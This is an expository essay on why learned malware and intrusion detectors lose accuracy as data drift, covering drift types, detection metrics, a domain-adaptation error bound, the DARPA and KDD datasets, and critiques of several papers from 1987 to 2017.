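# Why prediction systems trained on past patterns fail when their setting changes, with computer security as the main case

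## How a detector learns from past data, and what can change afterwards

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use such rules to spot fraudulent payments, and security companies use them to tell harmful programs from harmless ones. A rule works on new cases as long as they resemble the examples it was learned from. As new cases become less similar to those examples, the rule becomes less accurate, usually with no visible fault in the software. If the distribution of a problem's data changes over time, researchers call the change drift and the problem non-stationary.

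Drift is awkward to handle in computer security because some of the data come from people who profit from the detector's mistakes. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) attributes most drift in malware (malicious software) to this profit motive, which leads malware writers to disguise the telltale features of their programs and look for new ways to make money from them. Harmless software also changes, for reasons such as a new version of Android.

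A detector is a program that sorts files, network traffic or messages into harmful and harmless. A learned detector gets its sorting rule from past examples, each labeled harmful or harmless.

### From a pile of files to a frozen rule

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) includes both a data set and a working detector, so the steps are easy to follow. Anderson and Roth collected 1.1 million Windows programs and took labels for 800,000 of them from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file past dozens of antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They acknowledge that this makes the data set relatively easy to classify, because it leaves out the files on which the products disagree.

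Most learning methods need each example as a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. EMBER's features include the size of the file, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it, and which operating-system functions the program calls. The number of possible function names is unlimited, so a fixed formula assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots in the list. Here $x$ is the finished list and $y$ is the label, which is 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless.

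The next step is fitting, in which the algorithm searches for a function $f$ whose scores $f(x)$ match the training labels as closely as possible. Anderson and Roth used boosted decision trees, a long series of small flow charts in which each new chart corrects some of the earlier ones' errors. The model gives each file a score between 0 and 1. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold $\tau$ and flag every file with $f(x) \ge \tau$. At a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model flagged under 0.1% of the harmless test files and about 93% of the malicious ones. A lower threshold would catch more malware but also raise more false alarms.

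After that, the detector applies the same $f$ and $\tau$ to every file until someone retrains it.

The method has changed little since. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,568 numbers per file but waits longer before labelling it. Its labels come from VirusTotal results collected at least 90 days after each file first appeared there, so a trustworthy label can take months to obtain. A file was labelled harmless if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. Files that fell in between were discarded.

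How a developer tests the rule matters as much as how the detector learned it. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that the held-out test examples are almost always drawn at random from the same pool as the training examples. A good score on such a test is evidence only of how well the rule handles similar examples. Both EMBER data sets are split by date instead. The 2024 edition has 52 weeks of files for training and the following 12 weeks for testing.

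### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 10,000 files arrive, of which 1,000 are malicious. The detector flags 950 of the malicious files and misses 50. It also flags 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones.

Recall is the share of malicious files caught, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false negative rate is the remainder, 5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files flagged, 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Precision looks at the matter from the analyst's desk, where 1,040 alarms have come in and 950 of them are right, which makes 91%. The F1 score combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean,

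$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.93. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, dreadful precision) or by flagging only the one file it is surest of.

The figures are invented but realistic. In tests by Joyce and colleagues, a classifier caught 94.48% of the malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%.

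### What can change

Learning from past data assumes that training and future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution $P(x, y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of features $x$ and label $y$. With enough training data, statistical theory then guarantees that a model's error on that data is close to its expected error on future examples. The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes.

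There are two ways to take the distribution apart, and both are useful:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

The first way describes which files arrive and how likely a file with given features is to be malicious. The second describes what share of files are malware and what malicious and harmless files look like.

**Covariate shift** is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose a new version of a phone's operating system offers new functions and harmless apps begin to use them. The mix of features changes, but an app with any given combination of features is as likely to be malicious as before. A rule that was accurate for every combination would stay accurate. Real models are accurate mainly for combinations that were common in their training data, and covariate shift produces more apps with combinations that were rare in it.

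**Label shift** is a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. If malware falls from 10% of files to 1%, but malicious and harmless files look the same as before, the detector in the example still has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In 10,000 files, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones and raises 99 false alarms on the other 9,900. Precision drops from 91% to 49%, although the detector is no worse at telling the two kinds apart. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring such base rates as a common pitfall in the field, and earlier work had criticised test sets with unrealistic shares of malware.

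Label shift usually changes $P(y \mid x)$ too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. Suppose that half of all malware and 5% of harmless programs are packed (their code is compressed or encrypted). If 10% of programs are malware, a packed program is malicious 53% of the time. If malware's share falls to 1% without any change to the programs themselves, the figure falls to 9%.

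**Concept drift in the strict sense** occurs when the correct label for files with the same features $x$, or the probability of that label, changes. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour) whose recorded features look just like those of harmless apps. A person may still see the difference. For example, a request for the phone's contact list is odd in a torch app and normal in a messaging app, but a detector that records only the request cannot tell the two apart.

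Concept drift can happen without any visible change in a detector's inputs. If spyware displaces harmless apps with identical features, the incoming $x$ looks the same as last year, but the right answers have changed. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which deals with attacks in network traffic, concludes that concept drift is both harder to observe than a shift in the data and more damaging. It is harder to observe by definition, but whether it is more damaging depends on how large each change is, and a big enough covariate shift can also do a lot of harm.

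A **class never seen before** can also appear after training. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) formally describes this as a label $y$ with $P(y) = 0$ at one time and $P(y) > 0$ later. For a program that names the family of each malicious file, every new family is such a class, and the program has no name for it. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues) explains that the program's confidence is then a poor warning because its probabilities add up to 1 over the families it knows. They measure whether a file fits family A better than family B, so a file that belongs to neither can still come out as A with high confidence.

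For a detector that only separates malicious files from harmless ones, the same new malware family does not add a class. It changes what malicious files look like, $P(x \mid y)$, and with it $P(x)$. Where the new files resemble harmless ones, $P(y \mid x)$ changes too. One event can therefore cause several of these shifts at once, and which ones it causes depends partly on the classes the detector has to distinguish.

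It is hard to tell afterwards which kind of shift has occurred. If the share of packed files among new arrivals falls, there may be less malware, or the makers of harmless software may be packing fewer of their files. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the data alone are not enough to determine whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, tried to measure covariate shift and concept shift separately on two collections of Android apps, and both measures rose over the first year of testing. However, their measure of concept shift compares the internal features that a trained network computes for old and new files. It does not directly compare the correct labels, so it is at best an indirect sign that $P(y \mid x)$ has changed.

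Partly for this reason, security researchers tend to call every kind of shift "concept drift". Barbero and colleagues and Alam and colleagues both mention this usage and then adopt it. Other terms also vary between papers. *FARM* (2026) classifies new versions of known families as covariate drift and unseen families as label drift, which differs from label shift as defined above. Webb and colleagues give "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in $P(y \mid x)$, while most authors use it for a change in $P(y)$. Comparing two papers therefore requires checking the symbols each uses to define its terms.

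### How fast it changes

Any of these changes can happen overnight or take years. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures the speed of a change by the number of examples that arrive before the new conditions are established.

Sudden drift happens at a particular time. For example, attackers may abruptly switch methods after defenders strengthen their systems, so that one day's data differ from the previous day's. Gradual drift takes place over a longer period. In Webb and colleagues' example, banks issue payment cards with a new kind of chip, which changes which frauds are possible. The new frauds spread as more customers receive the cards, and the drift stops when everyone has one. Some writers use "gradual" only for a period in which old and new patterns alternate, and call a slow change through intermediate stages "incremental". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) makes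 this distinction and warns that when patterns alternate, the first few examples of the new one are easy to mistake for noise.

In recurring drift, an old pattern returns, as when a malware family reappears after a year's absence. A model that has lost what it learned from its early training data then performs worse than one that has retained it. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), abrupt drift is the easiest to detect, while gradual and recurring drift need methods that draw on earlier knowledge of the data and the model.

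### Fewer alarms, more misses

In the same example some time later, 1,000 of the 10,000 files are still malicious, but 400 of those come from families that did not exist when the detector was trained. The detector still catches 95% of the 600 files from older families (570 files), but only 30% of the 400 from new families (120 files). The harmless files have not changed.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
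| Malicious files caught | 950 | 690 |
| Malicious files missed | 50 | 310 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 |
| All alarms | 1,040 | 780 |
| Recall | 95% | 69% |
| Precision | 91% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Files sorted correctly | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The detector now misses six times as many malicious files, but the people who run it see a quarter fewer alarms, nearly as large a share of them correct as before, and no extra complaints about blocked harmless files. An unwary manager might well conclude that the detector is working well. The failure shows up only in recall and F1, and nobody can compute either without knowing the true labels of files that raised no alarm.

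Those labels come late. Alam and colleagues report that files queue for sandboxes (isolated machines in which analysts run suspect files to watch what they do) and that human analysts are even scarcer. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) concludes that monitoring the error rate, the most common way to detect drift in other fields, is of limited use for malware. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. In a later scan, at least five products flagged each file.

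If EMBER2024 is a guide, a 40% share of new families is not plausible within a few months. In its 12 test weeks, families that were absent from the training year and had at least ten files made up under 1% of the malicious test files (2,709 files). Over longer periods a few families can dominate, as Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) found in Android apps from 2014 to 2018 in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*. They trained one classifier on the first six months. For each later month they trained a second on the same data plus half of that month's files, then compared the two on the other half. Two families, Dnotua and Airpush, accounted for most of the gap in performance. A third classifier, given the month's malware but none of its harmless apps, did almost as well as the second, so adding the harmless apps had made little difference. The result may not hold for other data, because the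 study used one data set, cut down to its five largest families.

Many intrusion detectors used in network monitoring learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Yang and colleagues warn that drift in harmless traffic can itself cause these systems to fail. When they fail this way, they raise more alarms.

The detector in the example still catches nearly a third of the new families, even though critics often call learned systems "brittle". Lohn takes the word to mean that a system works well within certain bounds and breaks readily outside them. He argues that deep neural networks (models built from many layers of simple computing units) do not quite fit this description, because their performance declines smoothly as inputs move away from the training data. A smooth decline is better than a collapse, but it is harder to notice.

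### A limit on the damage

Can anyone say in advance how much worse a detector will do on new data? The standard theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error of a rule $h$ on the old data, meaning the share of all examples it gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error on the new. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all rules that the learning method could have produced. Then, leaving aside a correction for finite samples,

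$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The error on new data is at most the error on old data, plus a distance between the two distributions of features, plus the best joint error.

Any two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of the old data and some fraction of the new data. Half the distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$, is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on the old and new data, where $h^*$ is the rule in $\mathcal{H}$ with the smallest such sum.

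The proof starts from the fact that $h$ can be wrong on new data only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher on new data than on old data. On old data they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these terms to the error of $h^*$ on new data gives the bound.

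The distance in this bound is attractive because it involves no labels. A closely related distance can be estimated by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. The worse the classifier does, the closer the two distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is intractable for most reasonable sets of rules, so they use approximations. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also describes the difficulty of estimating such distances as a practical weakness of the bound.

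The larger problem is $\lambda$. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring this term usually takes at least some labelled examples from the new data, which a defender lacks. Suppose the features stay the same but every label flips, an extreme case of strict concept drift. The distance is then zero, but any rule that errs on a share $e$ of the old data errs on $1 - e$ of the new. The two errors always add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$, and the bound is correct but useless because it allows an error of 100% or more. A small distance between old and new data is therefore reassuring only if there is already reason to think that one rule could work for both.

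The bound is the maximum possible error, and the actual error may be far lower. It also applies to the error rate across all files, which can hide a large fall in recall when most files are harmless. In the example above, that error rate rises by 2.6 percentage points, from 1.4% to 4.0%, while recall falls by 26 points.

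## From hand-written attack patterns to learned ones, 1987 to 2016

Researchers began designing intrusion detectors before they had labelled attacks to train them on. They did have audit logs, in which shared computers recorded who logged in, which files they opened and how much processor time they used. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, proposed in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) that a program could find break-ins by searching these logs for unusual activity.

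She hypothesized that intruders have to use a system abnormally to exploit it. Someone guessing passwords causes many failed logins, and someone with a stolen password may log in at an odd hour or from an odd place. The approach appealed to her partly because it required no list of the system's weaknesses. Most systems at the time had security flaws that their owners could not easily fix, and even a flawless system would not stop employees from abusing their legitimate access.

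Denning's model keeps a statistical profile of each user's past behaviour. In one version, the program calculates the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of a daily count and flags any new value outside the range $m \pm d \cdot s$, with $d$ chosen in advance. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/d^2$ of values fall outside this range, or 6.25% for $d = 4$, whatever their distribution. The guarantee assumes that new values come from the same distribution as the old ones. Denning allowed for some change by suggesting giving more weight to recent observations.

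Updating the profile also creates a problem. Suppose an employee prints an average of 20 pages a day, with a standard deviation of 5, so the upper limit at $d = 4$ is 40 pages. After 100 such days, she changes jobs and starts printing 50 pages every day. If each new day enters the profile with equal weight, the detector raises a false alarm on each of the first four days. By the fifth day, the mean has risen only to about 21, but the standard deviation has risen to about 7.6. This raises the limit to about 51 pages, so the alarms stop. An intruder could then print 50 pages a day from her account without setting off an alarm, even if the employee had returned to her old job.

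### Known attacks and known habits

Denning's design became known as anomaly detection. The network monitors described earlier work this way, learning only what normal traffic looks like. The main alternative was misuse detection, in which the detector holds descriptions of known attacks and flags whatever matches them. For example, an expert might write a rule that flags network traffic containing a string of characters that a particular break-in tool always sends. Some systems combined the two designs.

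A misuse detector misses a new kind of attack until somebody has noticed the attack, worked out how it operates and written a rule for it. Until then, nothing in the detector's output changes. In the notation used earlier, this failure comes from a change in $P(x \mid y)$ for attacks.

An anomaly detector can catch a new attack on the day it appears if the attack looks unusual. But it raises false alarms when $P(x \mid y)$ changes for harmless activity, as with the employee in the example, because it cannot distinguish a new habit from an intrusion. When there are too many false alarms, operators may raise the threshold, and then the detector misses attacks too.

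Misuse detectors can also raise many false alarms, since harmless traffic may contain the same strings as an attack. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, 1999) describes a test of a simple system that searched for keywords, as many commercial products did at the time. The system could catch every attack sent unencrypted, but its false alarm rate was extremely high.

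With machine learning, researchers could do misuse detection without hand-written rules, provided they had enough traffic labelled as attack or normal. Hardly any did, so the first large public collection of labelled traffic greatly influenced the field.

### The simulated air base

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced the collection with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cunningham and colleagues first considered recording a working Air Force network while attacking a few of its machines. They rejected this because no commander wants his network attacked, the recordings would contain private e-mail and passwords, and nobody could be sure that the supposedly normal traffic contained no real attacks. They also considered removing the sensitive parts of real traffic and then inserting attacks, but decided they could not do this reliably.

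So the team simulated a base. They measured which network services a real base used and how heavily, then wrote scripts that imitated managers answering mail, secretaries formatting memos and programmers compiling code. A handful of computers simulated thousands. Participants in the 1998 evaluation received seven weeks of labelled traffic for training and then two weeks of unlabelled traffic for testing. Most of the attacks were old, but the team had developed a few for the evaluation.

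The following year, the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, used a version of this traffic in the form of a table of about five million training connections. Each connection had 41 features, such as its duration and the number of failed logins. Researchers could now work on intrusion detection without knowing much about networks, and over the next decade many tested their algorithms on this table.

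Some studies reported catching 98% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues (2009) found that about 78% of the training records were duplicates of others, which helped explain the high scores. They trained 21 models using seven common learning methods, and all 21 agreed on the correct answer for about 98% of the records in the training file. Many studies had drawn both their training and test examples at random from that file, so a model could score well by matching test records to duplicates in its training examples.

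The simulation had also left accidental clues. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan (2003) analysed the 1999 edition of the DARPA data and found that a counter in the header of each packet took certain values only in hostile traffic, because of how Lincoln Laboratory had set up its machines. A detector could find these attacks by checking the counter alone, but that would not help it find attacks anywhere else.

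KDD's official test file was harder. It contained 14 types of attack absent from the training file, and the organisers announced that its distribution was different. The winning entry correctly classified 97% of the records of denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a machine), but only 8% of the records of attacks in which an outsider gained access to a machine. Many of these break-ins were of new types. Overall accuracy still looked good because floods made up about three quarters of the test records. Anyone who looked at the categories separately in 1999 could therefore have seen evidence that learned detectors had trouble with new attacks.

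In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh had doubted the DARPA evaluation for more basic reasons. Lincoln Laboratory claimed that its traffic resembled that of real bases but published little evidence for this, and none that the simulated traffic would set off false alarms at a realistic rate. Real networks carry a good deal of malformed but harmless traffic, some of it hard to tell from an attack. As far as McHugh could discover, the simulation included none. The traffic volume also seemed too low. It averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four training days he checked, compared with around 500 for a single university building with about 100 workstations.

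McHugh also objected that participants could tune their detectors to the mix of attacks and background traffic in the data. Scans, in which an attacker looks for weak points, were by far the most common attacks in reality, yet they made up only 64 of some 300 in the data. All the attacks that went beyond scanning targeted a few machines, so a participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base. A detector tuned this way will work elsewhere only if the mix is the same there, and McHugh thought it might be impossible to get accurate training data for every network.

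The data were still useful for comparing detectors on the same traffic, even though that traffic was artificial, and McHugh himself called the evaluation the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison that he knew of. But the data could not show how a detector's accuracy changes as attacks and harmless behaviour change. The same scripts ran on much the same simulated base for nine weeks, so harmless behaviour had little opportunity to change, and the files were fixed afterwards. A detector built in 2008 could get a near-perfect score on them without being tested on anything newer than 1998. To measure the effect of such changes, researchers need examples collected over a long period, and they have to test the detector on later examples than it was trained on. This became common in malware research only after 2016.

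### Outside the closed world

By 2010 researchers had published many papers on learned anomaly detectors for networks, but the detectors were rarely used in practice. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who both worked on the network monitor Bro, tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from product recommendation, character recognition and spam filtering, where machine learning was doing well.

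Learning algorithms are good at finding things similar to their training examples. An online shop can use records of which products people buy together to suggest a product to the next customer. A spam filter has thousands of examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and only has to determine which kind a new message resembles more. Anomaly detectors are meant to recognise attacks that nobody has seen before, but they usually learn from normal traffic alone, so they have no examples of attacks to compare new traffic with.

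A detector trained only on normal activity has to treat everything unlike its training data as suspect. Textbooks call this a closed-world assumption because it works only if the training examples cover all legitimate activity, which never happens on a real network. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding new ones, whereas its supporters had hoped to use it mainly to find new ones.

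An anomaly detector may not need complete coverage if its designers can find features by which attacks look unusual and harmless traffic almost never does. Many attacks are unusual, but harmless events often are too, and there are far more of them. Suppose a network carries 10 million connections a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector flags every attack and one in a thousand harmless connections. It raises about 10,100 alarms, and 99% of them are false. Most of the difficulties that Sommer and Paxson go on to list are reasons why it is hard to find features that separate attacks from harmless traffic well enough.

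They begin with the consequences of errors. A bad book recommendation costs the shop almost nothing. A spam filter can let some spam through, so its makers can set the threshold to protect legitimate mail. An intrusion detector can tolerate few errors of either kind, because every false alarm takes an analyst's time and a single missed attack may do serious damage.

Even a correct alarm may be of little help. A detector can report that a computer's web traffic does not match its profile, but the operator needs to know whether somebody has broken in. Sommer and Paxson call this distance between an anomaly and its meaning the semantic gap. Studying traffic cannot fully close this gap, because what counts as an attack depends on local rules. A company, for example, may forbid file-sharing that a university would allow.

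Normal traffic also varies much more than people tend to expect. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all swing widely within seconds or hours, with no attack and no lasting change in how people use the network. Totals over hours or days are steadier, but Sommer and Paxson point out that a simple threshold may be enough to spot a change in them, without machine learning. The variability of normal traffic seriously complicates the problem of drift, because a detector has to distinguish attacks from both lasting changes in harmless behaviour and its ordinary fluctuations.

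Researchers had few ways to test how well their detectors handled these problems. Real traffic contains private information, so organisations seldom share it, and the public DARPA and KDD data were by then more than ten years old. Traffic from a small laboratory network is easier to get but differs greatly from traffic at a large site. Attackers may also study a detector and adapt to it. Sommer and Paxson took this seriously but considered it less pressing for many sites, because evading a particular learned detector takes skill and effort, and most attackers have no reason to go to that trouble.

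They advised researchers to use machine learning narrowly. Before choosing an algorithm, researchers should decide which attacks they want to find, in what kind of network, and what consequences a missed attack or a false alarm would have there. They should also be able to explain why the chosen features separate those attacks from harmless activity. A detector that examines only the requests sent to one web application would fit this advice, because its developers can find out what legitimate requests look like. After testing a detector, researchers should examine individual successes and errors to see what it has learned, a step that would have exposed the accidental clue in the DARPA packets. They add that sometimes a learning algorithm is most useful for finding a feature that a person can use to write an ordinary rule.

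*Outside the Closed World* argues from experience and reports no experiment, so it does not show how quickly any detector gets worse. It also applies less directly to programs that examine files. A malware detector such as the EMBER model has plenty of examples of both malicious and benign files, and if new malware is mostly a variation on old malware, the detector is doing what Sommer and Paxson said machine learning does well. LeDoux and Lakhotia (2015) were optimistic, arguing that malware writers reuse patterns when they create new programs and that analysts can exploit the resulting similarities. Researchers can measure how long those similarities last.

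### Do malware families drift?

Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, set out to track how malware families change over time, and believed they were the first to do so. They distinguished three causes of change. Malware writers add functions and fix bugs, as other programmers do. They switch to new compilers and libraries, which alters the finished file even if their own code is unchanged. They also run their programs through packers, which can produce any number of different-looking copies.

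Singh and colleagues left packing out because packed code looks random, so they saw no point in searching it for trends. An antivirus company gave them more than 3,500 files, already unpacked, from three families (Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient). They ordered the files by the creation time recorded in each one, which ranged from 2003 to 2009.

They described each file mainly by its pairs of consecutive instructions, such as a "push" followed by a "call". A pair counts for more if it is frequent in the file and rare in other files:

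$$w_i = \frac{n_i}{n} \cdot \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times pair $i$ occurs in the file, $n$ is the total number of pairs in the file, $N$ is the number of files and $N_i$ is the number of files that contain the pair. There were tens of thousands of different pairs, too many to follow one by one, so Singh and colleagues proposed two summary measures.

One measure, relative temporal similarity, compares an early file from a family with every later one. If $a$ and $b$ are the lists of weights for two files, their similarity is

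$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|},$$

which is 1 if the two files have the same pairs in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. In a family that drifts steadily, the similarity should fall as the files get newer. Singh and colleagues checked this on Agobot, a malware kit whose functions can be switched on one at a time, and the similarity fell with each added function as expected.

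The other measure tracks metafeatures, their term for properties of the whole set of pairs. They used two metafeatures, the number of different pairs in a file and the frequency of the pair that occurs in the most files of the family.

Singh and colleagues expected to see drift in the real families and found hardly any. The similarity of later files to the early one stayed in flat bands. Each family seemed to contain several kinds of program, all of which appeared throughout the period with little change. The metafeatures were flat too. Most Agent files had between 4,000 and 5,000 different instruction pairs, whatever their date. When they used byte pairs instead, Agent did show sudden jumps, so the amount of drift depended on how they described the files.

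Finally, they trained four kinds of classifier, once on an older set of 1,825 files and once on a newer set of 1,851, and tested both versions on the same 2,325 files. The table gives the percentage of test files each version classified correctly, first when it only had to separate malware from harmless files and then when it also had to name the malware family.

| Classifier | Malware or harmless: older training set | Malware or harmless: newer training set | Family: older training set | Family: newer training set |
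|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (J48) | 99.78 | 99.69 | 97.29 | 96.25 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.62 | 99.00 | 94.79 | 95.01 |
| Support vector machine (SMO) | 99.87 | 99.95 | 97.63 | 96.90 |
| Nearest neighbour (IB3) | 70.77 | 44.87 | 93.16 | 91.39 |

Newer training data made almost no difference, except to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which became 26 points worse. Singh and colleagues do not explain this strange result. They concluded that drift in these families was negligible and that a classifier trained on such features would not need frequent retraining. They also warned that their findings might not hold for malware in general, and that the small data set and the choice of features could have influenced them.

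Although the files span seven years, 1,548 of the 1,902 Agent files have one of three creation times, all within ten days in December 2008. Singh and colleagues suspected that many files in these groups were copies of one original program that had been packed in different ways and then unpacked. If so, much of the apparent stability comes from comparing a program with itself. The harmless files were all Windows XP system libraries, which are probably easier to tell from malware than the programs people download. The paper gives no dates for the test set, describing it only as a mix of samples, so the table cannot show how the older classifiers would have done on later files.

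The finding is still useful because it separates changes in the outer layer of packing from changes in the code underneath. In these three families, the packing changed constantly while the code changed little. A detector that can get through the packing may therefore stay accurate for longer than one that examines files as they arrive. Singh and colleagues concluded that detectors should use the type of feature that drifts least. Researchers are still working out which features those are. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026), for example, learns readable rules for a family at different times and compares them to find the features responsible for a change.

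The 2012 study followed three existing families, so it could not detect the arrival of new ones. Chow and colleagues later traced most of the lost accuracy in their Android data to two families. The two results are compatible, because a detector trained on Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient might keep recognising all three for years and still miss much of the malware that reaches its users, if most of that malware comes from families that appeared after its training.

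## The argument of Wirkuttis and Klein, 2017

In *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, Wirkuttis and Klein (2017) recommended machine learning as a remedy for security software that cannot keep up with change. Seven years earlier, Sommer and Paxson had explained why so few networks used learned detectors. Nadine Wirkuttis was a doctoral student in Okinawa and a former intern at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, where Hadas Klein managed the cyber security programme. The institute published their article in the first issue of its journal *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security*. The article is an overview of the field and contains no new experiments. It makes a hopeful claim about learned systems and later a doubtful one that is hard to reconcile with the first.

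### From rigid patterns to learning machines

Wirkuttis and Klein start with the tools that organisations already had. They write that most of these tools look for known attacks and cannot adjust by themselves when their surroundings change. People can adjust them, but only slowly.

They attribute this rigidity to how people build the tools. A misuse detector needs a description of attacks and an anomaly detector needs a description of normal activity. In their account, security experts write both from experience. Networks change constantly, so the descriptions become inaccurate, and misuse detectors miss attacks while anomaly detectors raise false alarms. Experts then have to readjust the system by hand and decide how to respond to each warning.

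This account is too simple in two ways. First, either description can cause either kind of error. For example, the keyword search in the DARPA evaluation relied on descriptions of attacks and still raised a great many false alarms. Second, and more importantly, experts did not write all the patterns by hand. Denning's 1987 design already took its patterns from past records, and it also had trouble with change.

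Traditional programs follow fixed procedures, but Wirkuttis and Klein write that techniques from artificial intelligence can "adapt automatically to the dynamics of their environment". They discuss software agents that monitor different parts of a network and share their findings, neural networks, and expert systems that advise security staff. They acknowledge that an expert system built from rules cannot learn new rules or change its old ones. A neural network, however, can find the patterns of normal and abnormal traffic in past data without an expert to write them down. They add that deep neural networks can predict attacks and might open a new phase of cybersecurity.

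In their conclusion, Wirkuttis and Klein write that AI systems are "not yet able to adjust fully and automatically to changes in their environment". These systems also cannot learn every type of attack, or choose and apply countermeasures on their own, so people and AI have to work together.

The article attributes brittleness mainly to hand-made patterns and proposes learning as the remedy. It briefly questions whether learned systems can adapt, but reports no experiment on this. An earlier list of drawbacks covers the need for human decisions, privacy, gaps in the law and ethics, but does not mention that a learned detector can go out of date.

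### Learned once, then fixed

The hopeful claim and the doubtful one conflict because "learning" can mean either fitting a model to past data once or continuing to change the model while it is in use. Only a program that does the second adapts. Wirkuttis and Klein move from one meaning to the other without saying so, and their main example of a learned detector learns only in the first sense. Each data packet has a header that holds details such as its length, source and destination. In a preparatory step, a neural network learns what the headers of normal packets look like. The detector then compares every later packet with those patterns and rejects any that do not match.

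Suppose the controllers in a power station send readings in packets of at most 200 bytes. An engineer writes a rule that rejects anything above 250 bytes, and a neural network trained on a month of traffic learns much the same limit. Then a software update makes the controllers send packets of 300 bytes, and both detectors reject all of them until someone intervenes. The engineer only has to change one number, while the owner of the neural network has to record new traffic, make sure it contains no attacks and retrain the network.

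A hand-written rule is easier to fix than a learned detector when the rule depends on a single number. But no expert could revise a pattern of hundreds of interacting features by hand, while retraining the detector might take an afternoon. Learning can therefore make updates much easier, though someone still has to notice that the detector needs an update and find suitable data for it. Wirkuttis and Klein do not discuss retraining.

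A detector could retrain itself on all new activity, but then, as with the employee's printing, it might learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal. A person therefore has to decide which changes are harmless. This is a better reason for keeping people involved than the one Wirkuttis and Klein give, because their "not yet" suggests that the difficulty will disappear as the technology matures.

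### A perfect score and an unknown worm

Wirkuttis and Klein take their example of the neural network that checks headers from *Neural Network Based Intrusion Detection System for Critical Infrastructures* (Linda, Vollmer and Manic, 2009), a study for the Idaho National Laboratory. Linda and colleagues recorded traffic from a working critical infrastructure and calculated features over short windows of it. They trained the network on these features and on randomly generated "intrusion vectors", artificial examples that stood in for attacks. On traffic it had not seen before, the network caught every intrusion attempt and raised no false alarms.

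Wirkuttis and Klein report the perfect score correctly, but they say that the network learned from normal traffic and omit the artificial attacks it also trained on. Including those attacks was sensible because they let the network learn a boundary around normal traffic without a collection of real break-ins, which helps explain how it could catch attacks that nobody had described to it.

A detector that raises no false alarms on $n$ independent harmless examples could still have a true false positive rate as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 harmless examples, the limit is 0.03%, which would allow 3,000 false alarms a day on the network with 10 million daily connections from the earlier example.

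The setting probably helped too, because industrial controllers repeat the same few exchanges, which makes their normal traffic easier to describe than that of an office or a university. Linda and colleagues designed their detector for this kind of network, much as Sommer and Paxson later advised. The result supports the claim that a learned detector can catch new attacks while normal traffic stays the same, but it isn't evidence about what happens when normal traffic changes, because "previously unseen" traffic may come from the same distribution as the training data.

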